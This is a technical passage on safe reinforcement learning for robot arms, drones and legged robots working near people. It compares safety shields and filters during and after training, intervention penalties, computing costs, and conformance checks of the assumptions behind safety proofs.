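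The experiments agree with the theory. Markgraf and colleagues trained policies on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a heating and electricity system, and a point that steers around obstacles. With TD3, an off-policy algorithm whose policy outputs a single action, putting the safeguard in the environment worked clearly better than putting it in the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the results were close. Several runs with the safeguard in the policy never converged. *X-Safe* cites such instabilities as a reason to use masking instead of projecting actions to the edge of the safe set.

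#### Getting the gradient back

In the environment arrangement, the usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

$$r^* = r - w \, \| a - a^\varphi \|^2 .$$

With $w = 1$, the penalty is 0.0125 for the proposal (0.1, 0.1) and 0.05 for the proposal (0.2, 0.15). The critic now slopes towards the safe set instead of being flat.

When the safeguard is part of the policy, adding a penalty to the reward doesn't help, because the penalty's gradient still has to pass through the same derivative. The penalty has to reach the proposed action another way. The squared correction can be added directly to the policy's training loss, but this only accounts for the current step and has no effect once the proposed action reaches the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates all future penalties from the proposed action. This can move the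 policy's actions further inside the safe set, since an action at the edge may lead to more corrections later. Pham and colleagues had earlier used two updates for OptLayer, one for the proposed action and its penalty and one for the executed action.

These remedies changed the result for TD3. On every task, at least one of the improved versions with the safeguard in the policy matched or beat the penalised environment version. The improved versions took 3 to 12 times as long to compute, mainly because of the derivatives. The main comparison shows each method at the best of four penalty weights, which favours methods that are sensitive to the weight. On the pendulum, large weights made the environment version perform considerably worse.

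The environment arrangement is more practical for a robot arm. Markgraf and colleagues assume that the safe set is convex, which is not generally true for an arm among obstacles, and their theory does not cover PPO or SAC. A shield that brakes for people is even less suited to the policy arrangement. It runs many pass-or-fail tests per action, and the results depend on where the person moves, so there is no useful derivative.

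### Training a drone with its filter switched on

A designer could avoid all this by training without a safety function and adding one afterwards. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested the drawbacks of this approach in *Safety Filtering While Training*. They trained PPO policies to fly a simulated quadrotor in a figure of eight. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure, so following the figure exactly would have broken the limits. Their filter is a form of projection that plans 20 commands ahead to make sure the quadrotor can still reach a safe set.

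Training was changed in three ways. The filter corrected actions during training, the reward included a penalty of $\alpha$ times the squared correction, and episodes began only in states from which the filter could find a safe flight. PPO stored the action the policy proposed, before any correction. Each version was trained five times and tested from 100 starting states. The highest possible return was 250.

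| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| All three changes, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| All three changes, $\alpha$ = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, $\alpha$ = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
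| All three changes, $\alpha$ = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

Training with the filter raised the return by about 7% compared with the plain baseline, but by only 2% compared with the best policy trained without it. The second difference is small relative to the standard deviation of about 14 points. Plain training needed 2.5 times as many steps to pass a return of 200 as training with filtered actions and safe starts. The remaining 0.2% of violations occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the limits so that the filter always had a solution.

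The flights also became smoother. A policy trained without the filter keeps steering toward the limit and the filter keeps correcting it, which makes the drone jerk. The measure of how abruptly the commands change fell from 16.4 for the plain baseline to 7.5 at $\alpha = 1$ and 3.0 at $\alpha = 100$. The repeated braking of a shielded arm is a similar problem, so a penalty could plausibly reduce it too.

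At $\alpha = 0.1$, removing the filter cut the return from 212.6 to 11.2 because the policy had come to rely on it. Larger penalties prevented this drop, but every policy still broke the limits without the filter. These results are a reason to doubt the plan of *CBF-RL*, which filters a humanoid's actions during training and then removes the filter. A policy for an arm beside a person should keep its shield permanently, so that its dependence on the shield does no harm.

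In a further test, they trained policies in a more realistic simulation and flew each one five times on a small real quadrotor. The average return was 263.5 for the plain baseline and 316.1 for training with the filter at $\alpha = 1$. A baseline with a penalty for violations reached 311.7, so again most of the gain was possible without the filter. However, that baseline broke limits in 14.3% of its training steps, compared with 6.3% for the filtered version, and these would have been real violations if the training had taken place outside a simulator.

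### A shield with a usable gradient

The slow part of putting a projection into the policy is solving an optimisation problem and differentiating the solution. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) avoids this by using only one limit, so a simple formula gives the solution. The robot is a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2, and the danger is that it falls over.

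They first train five neural networks to predict whether the robot will stay up for the next $H$ steps. Near the proposed action $a$, they approximate the prediction by a straight line with slope $g$, which turns the safety condition into $g \cdot a \ge c$. The shield then executes

$$\tilde a = a + \frac{\max(0,\; c - g \cdot a)}{\|g\|^2 + \sigma^2 / \lambda} \; g ,$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the five networks disagree and $\lambda$ is a constant. Without the term $\sigma^2/\lambda$, this is the ordinary projection onto a single limit.

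PPO trains the policy with an added *anticipation loss*, the squared distance between the policy's average action and the executed one. This is essentially the squared correction that Markgraf and colleagues tested as an addition to the training loss, so it probably has the same weakness of moving the policy's proposed actions only as far as the edge of the safe set.

The shielded robots fell less often than robots trained with plain PPO or with a learned barrier function, both when random noise disturbed their actions and when something pushed them. The advantage was largest on uneven ground and with frequent disturbances. Predicting 25 steps (half a second) ahead worked best. At 50 steps, the predictions overestimated the danger and the shield interfered too much. These comparisons change the predictor, the shield and the training loss together, so they don't show how much the anticipation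 loss contributed.

This design is unsuitable as the only protection for a person. When tested on the last five steps of each episode, the predictor classed 8% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 18% on uneven ground. The formula also corrects the action less when the networks disagree more, which is when a person needs more caution. Ju and colleagues partly offset this by giving extra weight to the most pessimistic networks. The anticipation loss is easier to reuse because it needs only the proposed and executed actions, so a designer could add it to any outer-loop check.

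### Preventing emergency stops

A shielded arm that makes an emergency stop every few seconds is still safe, but people are unlikely to want to work beside it. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff tried several ways to make these stops less frequent without weakening the shield.

The first approach tested was a fixed penalty for every use of the shield. In the test task, taken from a set of simulated benchmarks called Safety Gym, a small wheeled robot has to reach the correct one of several buttons while obstacles move around it. A penalty of 0.01 had no effect on how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot learned to put avoiding the shield above everything else, and its task performance collapsed. A value in between might have worked, but finding it takes repeated training runs, and there is no reason to expect it to suit another task.

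#### Testing the whole action first

Their alternative is the extra outer-loop check described earlier. Before each action, it builds a *verification trajectory* from the entire action, which lasts $L$ time steps, followed by a full stop:

$$\chi_V(t) = \begin{cases} \chi_I(t) & t_0 \le t \le t_L \\ \chi_F(t) & t_L \le t \le t_V . \end{cases}$$

If this trajectory could meet the person anywhere, the program looks for another action.

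*Proactive replacement* draws random actions from the full range, up to a fixed number, and takes the first that passes the same test. *Proactive projection* looks for a nearby target instead:

1. Compute everywhere the person could be until the end of the verification trajectory, and enlarge this region by the radius of the robot's capsule and a small margin.
2. If the robot is already inside the enlarged region, choose the nearest point outside it as the new target.
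3. Otherwise, draw a straight line from the robot's current position $p_0$ to the end of the verification trajectory $p_V$, and find the largest $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for which the line from $p_0$ to $p_0 + \alpha (p_V - p_0)$ stays outside.
4. Plan a motion to the new target and test it. If it fails, reduce $\alpha$ and try again, up to a fixed number of times.

Suppose the planned motion would take the gripper 20 cm towards a person, and the enlarged region begins 12 cm ahead. Then $\alpha$ is 0.6, and the gripper advances 12 cm at most. The arm still makes progress, whereas a random action would probably have taken it somewhere else.

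#### Results on the arm

The extra check cut emergency stops on the arm from 2.5% of RL steps to around 0.25%, with little or no loss of reward. Each episode lasted 400 steps, so emergency stops fell from about ten per episode to about one.

These figures include only the shield's interventions, not the actions that the extra check replaced, so they don't show that the policy was overridden less often overall. This hardly matters to the person at the table, because a changed target is much less disturbing than a sudden stop. In a video of the real arm, it moves away from the person and follows smoother paths when the extra check is used.

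#### Why constrained learning failed

Thumm and colleagues also tried constrained reinforcement learning, with each step that triggered the shield counting as a cost. Their algorithm, PID-Lagrangian, trains the policy to maximise

$$J(\pi) - \lambda \, \big( J_C(\pi) - \beta \big) ,$$

with the return $J$, the cost $J_C$ and the limit $\beta$ as before. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, much as a thermostat controls a heater. In effect, $\lambda$ is an intervention penalty that adjusts itself during training.

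On the arm, this never produced a policy that both did the task well and triggered fewer stops, even after an exhaustive search for good settings. Thumm and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the task. The policy's observations may be another cause. They contained the direction to the target and the distance from the gripper to the person's head, but nothing about the hands or the direction to the person, so the policy couldn't learn to avoid an approaching hand. The extra check, by contrast, used the full model of the person's body.

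Constrained learning did poorly in other studies too. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) didn't converge in the drone experiments of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues. In one task in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, CPO's return was well below the return of policies trained under a filter. CPO was the least successful method in the handover tests of ContactRL.

In Safety Gym, PID-Lagrangian was useful only for reducing wrong button presses, which it did considerably. Touching a wrong button counts as a violation there, and the correct button changes at the moment of contact, so a robot that has stopped on the correct button can suddenly be in violation. The shield could not cover this rule because it relies on a stopped robot being safe. PID-Lagrangian is a reasonable tool for rules like this, where a violation is only a nuisance.

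#### Why random replacement did less well in Safety Gym

In Safety Gym, projection greatly reduced the shield's interventions in all four versions of the tasks, but the return was slightly lower than with the shield alone. Replacement was less effective because, according to Thumm and colleagues, random sampling often found no action that passed the safety check.

This is probably due in large part to how the two robots' actions are defined. The arm's action is a change of position, and with one person nearby, many directions lead away from that person. The wheeled robot's action is a forward acceleration and a turning rate, held constant for the whole step, while the robot is already rolling and has obstacles on several sides. Only a small fraction of random actions may steer it clear of the obstacles, so a limited number of samples can easily miss them all.

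The neutral action, which is executed when the search fails, may also be less helpful for the wheeled robot. A zero action keeps the arm where it is, but if the wheeled robot also uses zero, it stops accelerating and keeps rolling. With the drag and mass that Thumm and colleagues give, a robot moving at 1 metre per second would coast for about half a metre, quite possibly into the situation the check was meant to prevent.

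### Why penalties worked in one study and failed in another

A constant penalty worked best for Krasowski and colleagues but failed for Thumm and colleagues, although the same research group ran both studies. The difference in tasks matters. Krasowski's pendulum and quadrotor have to settle at a point well inside the safe region, so a policy that avoids interventions also gets better at its task. Thumm's wheeled robot has to pass between moving obstacles to reach a button, and the easiest way to avoid interventions is to stay away from the buttons.

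Markgraf and colleagues provide the best evidence for this explanation, because they tried both kinds of task with the same method. With A2C, penalties clearly improved results on the pendulum and the quadrotor but made them slightly worse on the navigation task, where an obstacle always stands between the start and the goal.

This kind of conflict is harder to escape early in training. Suppose reaching a button earns a reward of 1, and the robot at first triggers 20 interventions on the way. If each intervention carries a penalty of 0.01, the total penalty is 0.2 and the trip is still worthwhile. If each carries a penalty of 0.1, the total is 2, so the robot does better by not going. It then never gets the practice it needs to make the trip with two interventions, which would bring the total penalty down to 0.2.

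Conflict alone doesn't make penalties fail, though. The drone's figure of eight also lay partly outside the limits, but the return stayed between 210 and 214 while $\alpha$ varied by a factor of 100. The form of the penalty probably explains this. A fixed penalty is the same whether a proposed action is slightly or extremely unsafe. A squared penalty is 100 times smaller for a correction of 0.05 than for one of 0.5, so the policy can work close to the limit with almost no penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that the squared correction worked best of the penalties they tried, and Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often beat constant ones.

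How predictable the penalty is depends on the type of safety function. A filter that corrects an action before it starts always responds the same way to the same state and action, so the penalty is predictable. A shield that monitors moving people or obstacles may interrupt an action one time and allow it the next. This makes the penalty noisy, and the policy can reliably reduce the penalty only by keeping far away from them.

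For an arm beside a person, a penalty proportional to the size of the correction is therefore a sensible addition to the outer-loop check for collisions with the table. For reducing emergency stops, there is better evidence for testing the whole action in advance than for a penalty. If the shield's interventions are penalised anyway, plotting them alongside the success rate can show whether the arm has learned to avoid its task, in which case both fall towards zero.

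## Measuring the cost in training time and task success

To measure how much a shield slows training or lowers task success, a researcher has to train the same policy with and without it. Thumm and Althoff did this for an arm beside a moving person, and theirs is still one of the few such comparisons. They found almost no such effect in one task, and in the other the arm learned the task only with the shield.

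### What a fair comparison needs

The two versions should share the same algorithm, settings, tasks and recordings of people, and differ only in the shield. Each version also needs several training runs with different random *seeds*, the numbers that determine the network's starting weights and its random actions, because results can vary widely between runs. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) tests an extra reward for keeping away from obstacles, using 30 seeds per version. With the ordinary reward, nine of the 30 policies were still colliding when training ended. If 30% of runs fail this way, a researcher who trains five policies has a 17% chance of seeing no failures.

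Task success and collisions should be counted separately. In the same study, the extra reward eliminated collisions sooner, but the policies trained with it ended up reaching 93.5% of their goals, compared with 99.0% for the others. The goals they missed were mostly at the far edge of the area.

For an arm beside a person, these are the measures worth keeping apart:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
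| Success rate | Share of episodes in which the arm finishes its task in time |
| Dangerous collisions | Episodes in which the moving arm hits the person |
| Harmless contacts | Episodes in which the person touches the stopped arm |
| Interventions | Share of RL steps in which a safety function changes or stops the motion |
| Training steps | RL steps needed to reach a chosen success rate |
| Computing time | Processor time per RL step, with the shield on and off |

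The intervention rate alone is a poor measure of the cost, since emergency stops could fall from 2.5% to 0.25% of RL steps with hardly any change in reward. Rates also need a clear denominator. Mulkana and colleagues report one violation in 1,000 simulated episodes for ContactRL but give the rate as 0.20%, which would be two violations.

An arm can also reduce its collision rate by doing less work. Kiemel and colleagues trained arms to reach targets beside a simulated person, with a learned backup policy that took over when the estimated risk was too high. In one pair of runs, a stricter risk threshold raised the average time between collisions from 96 to 191 seconds, but the arm reached only 0.49 targets per second instead of 0.79. Targets reached per collision rose only from 76 to 94, or about a quarter, so most of the apparent gain in safety came from working more slowly.

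Interventions in those two runs became more frequent during training, rising from 6.5% to 10.0% of actions with the looser threshold and from 7.5% to 16.3% with the stricter one. This is probably because the trained arm moved towards the person to reach its targets, while the random actions at the start did not take it that way. A count taken only at the beginning of training would therefore have underestimated the later intervention rate.

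### Random goals: the same success, without the collisions

In Thumm and Althoff's first experiment, the six-joint arm starts each episode with all its joints at zero and has to reach a goal drawn at random from the whole joint space, excluding goals that would make it hit the table. The person's movements come from a public motion-capture recording of someone walking up to the desk and using a wrench. To stop the policy from memorising the recording, they shift the person by up to 20 centimetres in each horizontal direction and delay the start by up to a second.

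Training lasted 6,000 episodes of at most 100 RL steps each, or up to 600,000 steps in total. Both versions used SAC with the same settings.

| Outcome | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Success at the end of training | about 65% | about 65% |
| Dangerous collisions | about 20% of episodes | none |
| Person walks into the stopped arm | no figure given | about 10% |
| Time runs out | no figure given | about 25% |

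A 20% collision rate over 6,000 episodes means the robot hit the person roughly 1,200 times during training, and the resulting policy was no better than the shielded one.

The unshielded arm learned slightly faster, but this is weak evidence that shielding slows training, because Thumm and Althoff don't say how many seeds they used. If each point on their curves comes from one block of 30 episodes, chance alone would also shift a 65% success rate by about nine percentage points either way. A small delay would still make sense, because the shield sometimes slows the arm or holds it in place, and the policy learns little about reaching the goal from those RL steps. The unshielded arm keeps moving at full speed, and when it hits the person, it loses only the rest of that episode.

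Since the success rates were equal, the shield seems to have replaced most collisions with timeouts and harmless contacts rather than successes. If the unshielded arm still collided in 20% of episodes at the end, only about 15% of its episodes failed in some other way, compared with 35% for the shielded arm.

Thumm and Althoff checked the shielded arm's failures by hand and found that the person was blocking the way to most of the missed goals. A success rate of 65% may therefore be close to the best any policy could do in this task, which leaves little room for one version to outperform the other. The harmless contacts also count as failures only because any contact ends the episode. If it had continued, the arm might have reached some of those goals after the person moved away.

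### When the person blocks the direct path

For the second experiment, Thumm and Althoff chose a start and a goal so that the shortest path runs through the person. The goal varies only slightly and the person never blocks it, so the arm can always succeed by going around the person or waiting until they leave the table.

The unshielded arm hit the person in almost every episode during the first half of training. In the second half its collision rate fell to about 25%, but it still didn't learn to reach the goal. The shielded arm had no dangerous collisions and learned to go around the person.

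The difference probably arises because a collision ends the episode, while a shield only stops the arm. Without the shield, an arm that heads straight for its goal never reaches any states beyond the person. Hindsight experience replay can't supply them, because it only uses states that the arm reached later in the same episode, and all of those are on the near side of the person. With the shield, the episode continues and the policy tries other actions until one eventually takes the arm past the person. Hindsight replay can then turn that one pass into many training examples.

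The reward may have worsened the unshielded arm's results. The arm loses 1 point for each step it spends away from the goal and nothing extra for a collision. Ignoring discounting, an arm that hits the person after 10 steps loses 10 points, while one that waits for the full 100 steps loses 100. If the algorithm treats a collision as the end of all penalties, hitting the person early gives a higher score. But Thumm and Althoff also tried a large penalty for collisions and it didn't help, so the reward can't be the whole explanation.

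The comparison also gave the unshielded arm less practice, because it fixed the number of episodes rather than the number of RL steps. If collisions ended the first 3,000 episodes after 20 steps on average, the arm collected 60,000 steps from them instead of the 300,000 that full-length episodes would have given. It would also have received fewer network updates, since the program makes one per step. A comparison after equal numbers of RL steps would show how much this matters. It seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, because repeated collisions don't show the arm how to get around a person.

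Whether a shield speeds up learning therefore depends on how often a collision would have cut short a useful attempt. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* also reports faster learning with a filter and attributes it to the removal of unsafe exploration. The gain was larger in the Circle task than in the Goal task.

### Human-robot gym: harder tasks without an unshielded arm

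In human-robot gym, Thumm and colleagues trained a simulated Schunk arm on six of the eight tasks, using five random seeds for each method. The table lists their conclusion for each task.

| Task | Near a person, the shield | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | stops the arm | at every step | solved |
| Pick and place an object | stops the arm | only on success | solved |
| Lift a board together with a person | stops the arm | at every step | partly solved |
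| Hand an object to a person | slows the arm | only on success, delayed | partly solved |
| Take an object from a person | slows the arm | only on success, delayed | not solved |
| Stack objects together with a person | stops the arm | only on success, delayed | not solved |

Every agent in these experiments had the shield, so we can't use the results to measure its effect on training time or task success, or to attribute the low success in the last two rows to it. Thumm and colleagues point to other causes. They had rated both unsolved tasks as hard in both manipulation and human movement. One of these tasks uses the stopping mode and the other uses the contact mode, so the choice of mode doesn't explain the failures either.

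Every task comes with a hand-written expert policy, which needs no training, and the shield is optional. Running each expert with and without the shield would show how much the shield lowers a competent policy's success rate. This comparison wouldn't show how the shield affects learning, but it would reveal any task that the shield makes nearly impossible.

#### What expert data added

Thumm and colleagues compared plain SAC with three ways of using the expert. The simplest starts episodes at random points along recorded expert attempts, so the arm sometimes begins with the object already in its gripper. The second also rewards the arm for staying close to the states the expert passed through. The third rewards it for choosing actions similar to those the expert would choose.

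Expert data helped in the task where the arm earned a reward only on success. In that task, pick and place, rewarding actions similar to the expert's raised the success rate to nearly 100%, higher than the expert's own. Rewarding states similar to the expert's brought no significant improvement over starting in good positions. In reaching and lifting, where the arm received a reward at every step, none of these uses of expert data helped, presumably because the extra reward repeated what the ordinary one provided.

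The best method requires an expert that the program can query for an action in every state the arm reaches, and many tasks have no such expert. If one exists, it may be good enough to do the task without any learning. When comparing shields, it matters more that both versions get the same help, because a good starting position alone made a significant difference in the tasks with rare rewards.

#### Unseen human movements

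A policy trained on a few recordings might learn to fit those movements and fail with any others. Thumm and colleagues tested this in the lifting task, which depends more than most tasks on what the person does. They trained on seven of their nine recordings and tested on the other two. They repeated this with five different splits and five seeds per split, for 25 policies in total.

The reward on the unseen recordings was within the confidence interval of the reward on the familiar ones, and the success rate was only slightly lower. This suggests that the robot would perform about as well with other people who lift the board in roughly the usual way. But all nine recordings show the same task, and the researchers made them for that purpose, so the test provides little evidence of how the robot would perform with someone who puts down the board to answer the phone.

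### The cost in computing time

On a real arm, the shield's computation adds almost no training time. Each RL step lasts 200 milliseconds, and the shield runs its fifty checks while the arm is moving. At 0.5 milliseconds each, the checks take 25 milliseconds per step. A million RL steps therefore take 200,000 seconds, or nearly 56 hours, with or without the shield. The shield lengthens real training only if it increases the number of RL steps the arm needs.

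In a simulator, the same 25 milliseconds matter much more, because a simulation can run faster than real time. With the shield on, Thumm and Althoff's simulation ran about five times faster than real time, so an RL step took about 40 milliseconds and the full 600,000 steps would take 6.7 hours. If the checks and the physics ran one after the other, the shield took up to 25 of those 40 milliseconds, and removing it would save at most 4.2 hours.

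Training in human-robot gym took 17.61 seconds per thousand RL steps, or

$$\frac{17.61\ \text{s}}{1{,}000} \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 17{,}610\ \text{s} \approx 4.9\ \text{hours}$$

per million. This total includes the physics and the training of the networks, so it doesn't isolate the shield. With 25 checks per RL step, a thousand steps need 25,000 checks. At 0.5 milliseconds each, a figure from a different processor, that makes 12.5 seconds of processor time. On a single core, this would be 71% of the total. Spread evenly over the ten cores that the researchers used, it would be 1.25 seconds, or 7%. Only a timed run with the shield switched off could settle which is closer.

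Training five unshielded policies for a million steps each would take only about a day on the same machine, even one after another, and would also provide the missing comparison of success rates.

A slower safety function can lengthen training even when it reduces the number of steps needed. The filter that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used for their simulated drone solves an optimisation problem at every step, which made each training step about five times slower. Training with the filter needed 2.5 times fewer steps than ordinary training to pass a return of 200, so it took about twice as long overall. But filtered training with safe starting states reached 80% of its own final return in about a tenth of the steps, which would make it roughly twice as fast as ordinary training. Which version looks faster depends on the target, so a fair report gives the whole learning curve.

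In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' second, more detailed simulation, the filter increased the time per step by only about 14%, from 14.4 to 16.4 milliseconds. They attribute this to the slower simulator, which makes the filter's share of the time smaller. The filter also ran faster, adding 2 milliseconds per step compared with about 9 in the first simulation, probably because it planned only 10 commands ahead and used a simpler model of the drone.

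### Adding protection to a finished policy

Most recent comparisons on robot arms test protection that was added after training. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) tests a safety layer on a real Franka arm that picks up and places objects among obstacles. The average success rate was similar with and without the layer, but the arm took slightly longer paths with it. The study also reports a success rate that counts only safe attempts, which is sensible because an attempt that knocks over an obstacle shouldn't count as a full success.

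Römer and colleagues found similar results with a filter that brakes the arm along its path. Their real arm succeeded in about 80% of trials with the filter on or off. *X-Safe*, which also needs no retraining, lowered performance much less than earlier safeguards did.

These results may be too optimistic for reinforcement learning. Römer and colleagues' policies, like the one in X-Safe's main test, imitate human demonstrations, and people who demonstrate a task rarely steer the arm into things. A policy that learned by trial and error without a shield may rely on motions that a shield would block, and the one in Thumm and Althoff's second experiment probably did. They didn't test that policy with the shield switched on after training, although this would have been easy. With the shield, the arm might have stopped in front of the person, waited, and still reached its goal.

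ContactRL combines reinforcement learning with a shield added later. On the real arm, the average position error was between 1.7 and 4.2 centimetres, depending on the direction. Mulkana and colleagues attribute this partly to differences between the simulator and the real robot, and partly to the shield, which they say suppresses small corrections near the target. The second explanation is doubtful, because the shield only reduces speeds above 0.80 metres per second and an arm making small corrections moves much more slowly. The shield's contribution remains unknown without matching trials of the unshielded arm.

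### Protection during training

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in a Simulated Robotic Arm* (Kovač and Farkaš, 2023) compared ordinary PPO with a constrained version on a simulated Panda arm. The constrained version learned an equally good policy and kept to the safety limits better, but took longer to train. This pilot study used a soft constraint, which doesn't block any action, so the result doesn't show how much training time a shield would add.

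The most direct comparisons between protection during training and protection added afterward come from other kinds of robots. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone experiments, adding the filter to a trained policy lowered the return by about 22 points, and training with the filter and a penalty recovered about 14 of them. The unfiltered return isn't a fair target, however, because the drone earned part of it by flying outside the permitted space.

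*FAITH* (2026) reports a similar loss with a learned safety filter. When PPO trained without the filter's corrections, the policy didn't adapt to them and received less reward. Safety also fell slightly, possibly because the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which made a good filter harder to learn. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections.

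Adding a safety function during training may not be enough alone, though. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares safe and unsafe training with SHAC, an algorithm that computes its updates by differentiating through the simulator. With unmodified safety functions, performance fell even in tasks where the best action was safe. Adding a term that pulls unsafe proposed actions back towards the safe set raised performance with the projection safety function to the level of unsafe training. Performance with ray masking improved less. None of the tasks involved an arm, and the method needs a differentiable simulator, which is difficult to provide when the robot makes contact with objects.

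The loss in success rate also varies a great deal between tasks. In the simulated load-carrying tests of Li and colleagues, the filter lowered average success by eight percentage points. Success fell from 68.7% to 48.1% in a scenario called Needle Gate but stayed about the same in an L-shaped corridor, at 70.3% without the filter and 71.3% with it. Training methods adapted to the filter raised success to 58.3% in Needle Gate, still about ten points below the result without the filter, and to 75.0% in the corridor.

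*CBF-RL* found that policies trained with only a filter depended on it, as the drone did, and performed much worse without it. In the paper's example, only the policy trained with both the filter and an extra safety reward still reached its goal without the filter.

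## Checking that the guarantee holds on a real robot

A safety proof for a robot arm shows that the moving arm can't reach the person as long as the person, the sensors and the arm all stay within the limits the model assumes. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff argue that calculating with sets of possible motions, instead of single predictions, bridges the gap between simulation and reality. That is true only if the sets are large enough to contain what the real arm and person do. Anyone who has to accept or reject a claim of provable safety should test those limits on the actual machine, in the room where it will work.

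### The assumptions and their tests

| Assumption | How to test it | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors always detect the person | Reach in from every side, crouch, wear gloves and loose clothing, bring a second person | The arm keeps its speed as somebody approaches |
| Position error and delay stay within known bounds | Compare the readings with a more accurate instrument while the target moves fast | The measured hand trails behind the real one |
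| Nobody moves faster than the assumed limit | Record people doing the actual job and calculate their top speeds | A recorded hand lies outside the region predicted for it |
| The arm follows its planned motion within a known error | Log planned and measured joint angles at full speed with the heaviest load | Deviations exceed the bound, probably during hard braking |
| The arm brakes as modelled | Trigger stops at full speed, with the arm outstretched and loaded, both cold and after hours of work | Stops take longer or end further along the path than predicted |
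| The model contains every obstacle | Scan the workplace and compare, then add a box that the model lacks | The arm touches objects during motions that passed the check |
| The safety software meets its deadline | Log the slowest cycle and overload the computer on purpose | The arm brakes with nobody near, or carries on with an outdated command |

None of these tests has to put anyone in danger. A tester can move a dummy hand on a pole toward the robot, and most faults appear in the logs well before they lead to contact.

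An average computing time is not enough to show that the shield meets its deadline in every cycle. On the real Schunk arm, SARA shield ran 166.7 times a second, which leaves 6 milliseconds per cycle. Its average of 0.41 milliseconds is well within that limit, but the average doesn't show how long the slowest cycle took. Thumm and colleagues report an average of 1.00 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 5.02 milliseconds for their version of the reflected-mass method, which they hadn't optimised for speed. With that average and standard deviation, at least one calculation must have taken more than 25 milliseconds, which is longer than four cycles.

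Obstacles missing from the robot's model matter more once the robot is allowed to touch people. SARA shield needs a model of every fixed object that could trap a body part. If somebody parks a trolley beside the table and it isn't in the model, SARA shield may treat a hand trapped against it as free to move and apply the much higher energy limits for free contact.

Readers of these papers are most likely to overlook the assumption that the tracking error is bounded. Thumm and colleagues made this assumption about an ordinary feedback controller. To show that such a bound can be established, they cite *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021), which relies on conformance checking.

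### Conformance checking

*Conformance checking* tests whether the recorded behaviour of a real robot lies inside a model's predictions. The model predicts a set of possible outcomes for each moment, and the real outcome has to fall within it. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define the ideal as

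$$\mathcal{Y}_k(\text{model}) \supseteq \mathcal{Y}_k(\text{robot}) \qquad \text{for every time step } k ,$$

where $\mathcal{Y}_k$ is everything the sensors could measure at step $k$, for any permitted starting state and commands. If this is true and the model never enters an unsafe region, the robot doesn't either.

Nobody can record everything a robot could do, so the practical test uses a finite number of runs:

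1. Build an ordinary model that predicts a single motion.
2. Add bounded uncertainties for disturbances, sensor noise and errors in the model.
3. Record the real robot, and choose the smallest uncertainties for which every measurement falls inside the predicted set.
4. Record new runs. Any measurement outside the set refutes the model.

Suppose the model of a braking arm allows each joint to deviate by 0.002 radians from its planned angle, and one recording shows a deviation of 0.005. If the tip is 80 centimetres from that joint, it is 4 millimetres off when the model allows 1.6. The proof then no longer applies to this arm, even if nobody was in the room and nothing has gone wrong yet. The remedy is to raise the bound to at least 0.005 radians and have the shield use the larger regions that result.

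The result is a statistical guarantee about the robot, which is weaker than the hard proof about the model. If a team records 99 stops and sets the bound to the largest deviation among them, the chance that the next stop under the same conditions exceeds it is at most 1 in 100. An arm that makes one emergency stop per 400 RL steps of 200 milliseconds makes 45 stops an hour, so it could exceed the bound about every two hours. With 999 recorded stops, this falls to about once in 22 hours. Exceeding the bound injures someone only if a person is in exactly the wrong place at that moment. Even so, adding a margin beyond the largest recorded deviation has little downside and seems well worthwhile.

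The requirement of "the same conditions" is hard to meet for a robot that learns, because the policy's motions change throughout training. Recordings from the first day may not resemble the motions of the fifth. The test runs should therefore use random and extreme motions up to the joint limits, with every tool and load the arm will carry, rather than the policy's current motions.

Lützow and colleagues prove that conformance still holds when parts are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. A team could then check the camera, the controller and the arm separately. Four parts with three versions each would need 12 checks, instead of 81 to cover every combination. But the chances of failure can add up. If three parts each leave their predicted set in 1% of runs, at least one could do so in up to 3% of runs. After a design change, engineers can enlarge the uncertainty sets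 immediately and shrink them again when they have new recordings. The experiments used a car's brake system, not a robot arm.

Contact is harder to model because a robot behaves differently once it touches something. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) use a model that switches between different kinds of motion, with uncertainty in the switching as well. They fitted it to recordings of two three-joint robots.

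The same check works for people. Thumm and colleagues recorded six people at a workbench for a total of 90 minutes, and a program could use the recordings to test whether each hand stayed inside the region predicted for it a tenth of a second earlier. Such a test would support the speed limit for that kind of work. It wouldn't cover a person who trips, because people don't normally trip during a recording session.

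### What 50 milliseconds of delay cost

Every delay in the sensor adds to the distance a person may already have covered. For a hand at 2 metres per second and an extra delay of 50 milliseconds, this is

$$\Delta d = v \, \Delta t = 2\ \text{m/s} \times 0.05\ \text{s} = 0.1\ \text{m} .$$

An arm turning at 1 radian per second needed a gap of 34 centimetres between hand and gripper when the delay was 10 milliseconds, and 44 centimetres when it was 60 milliseconds. At 0.25 radians per second, the same increase in delay raised the required gap from 15 to 25 centimetres, so slow sensors are a particular handicap when the arm is working close to a person.

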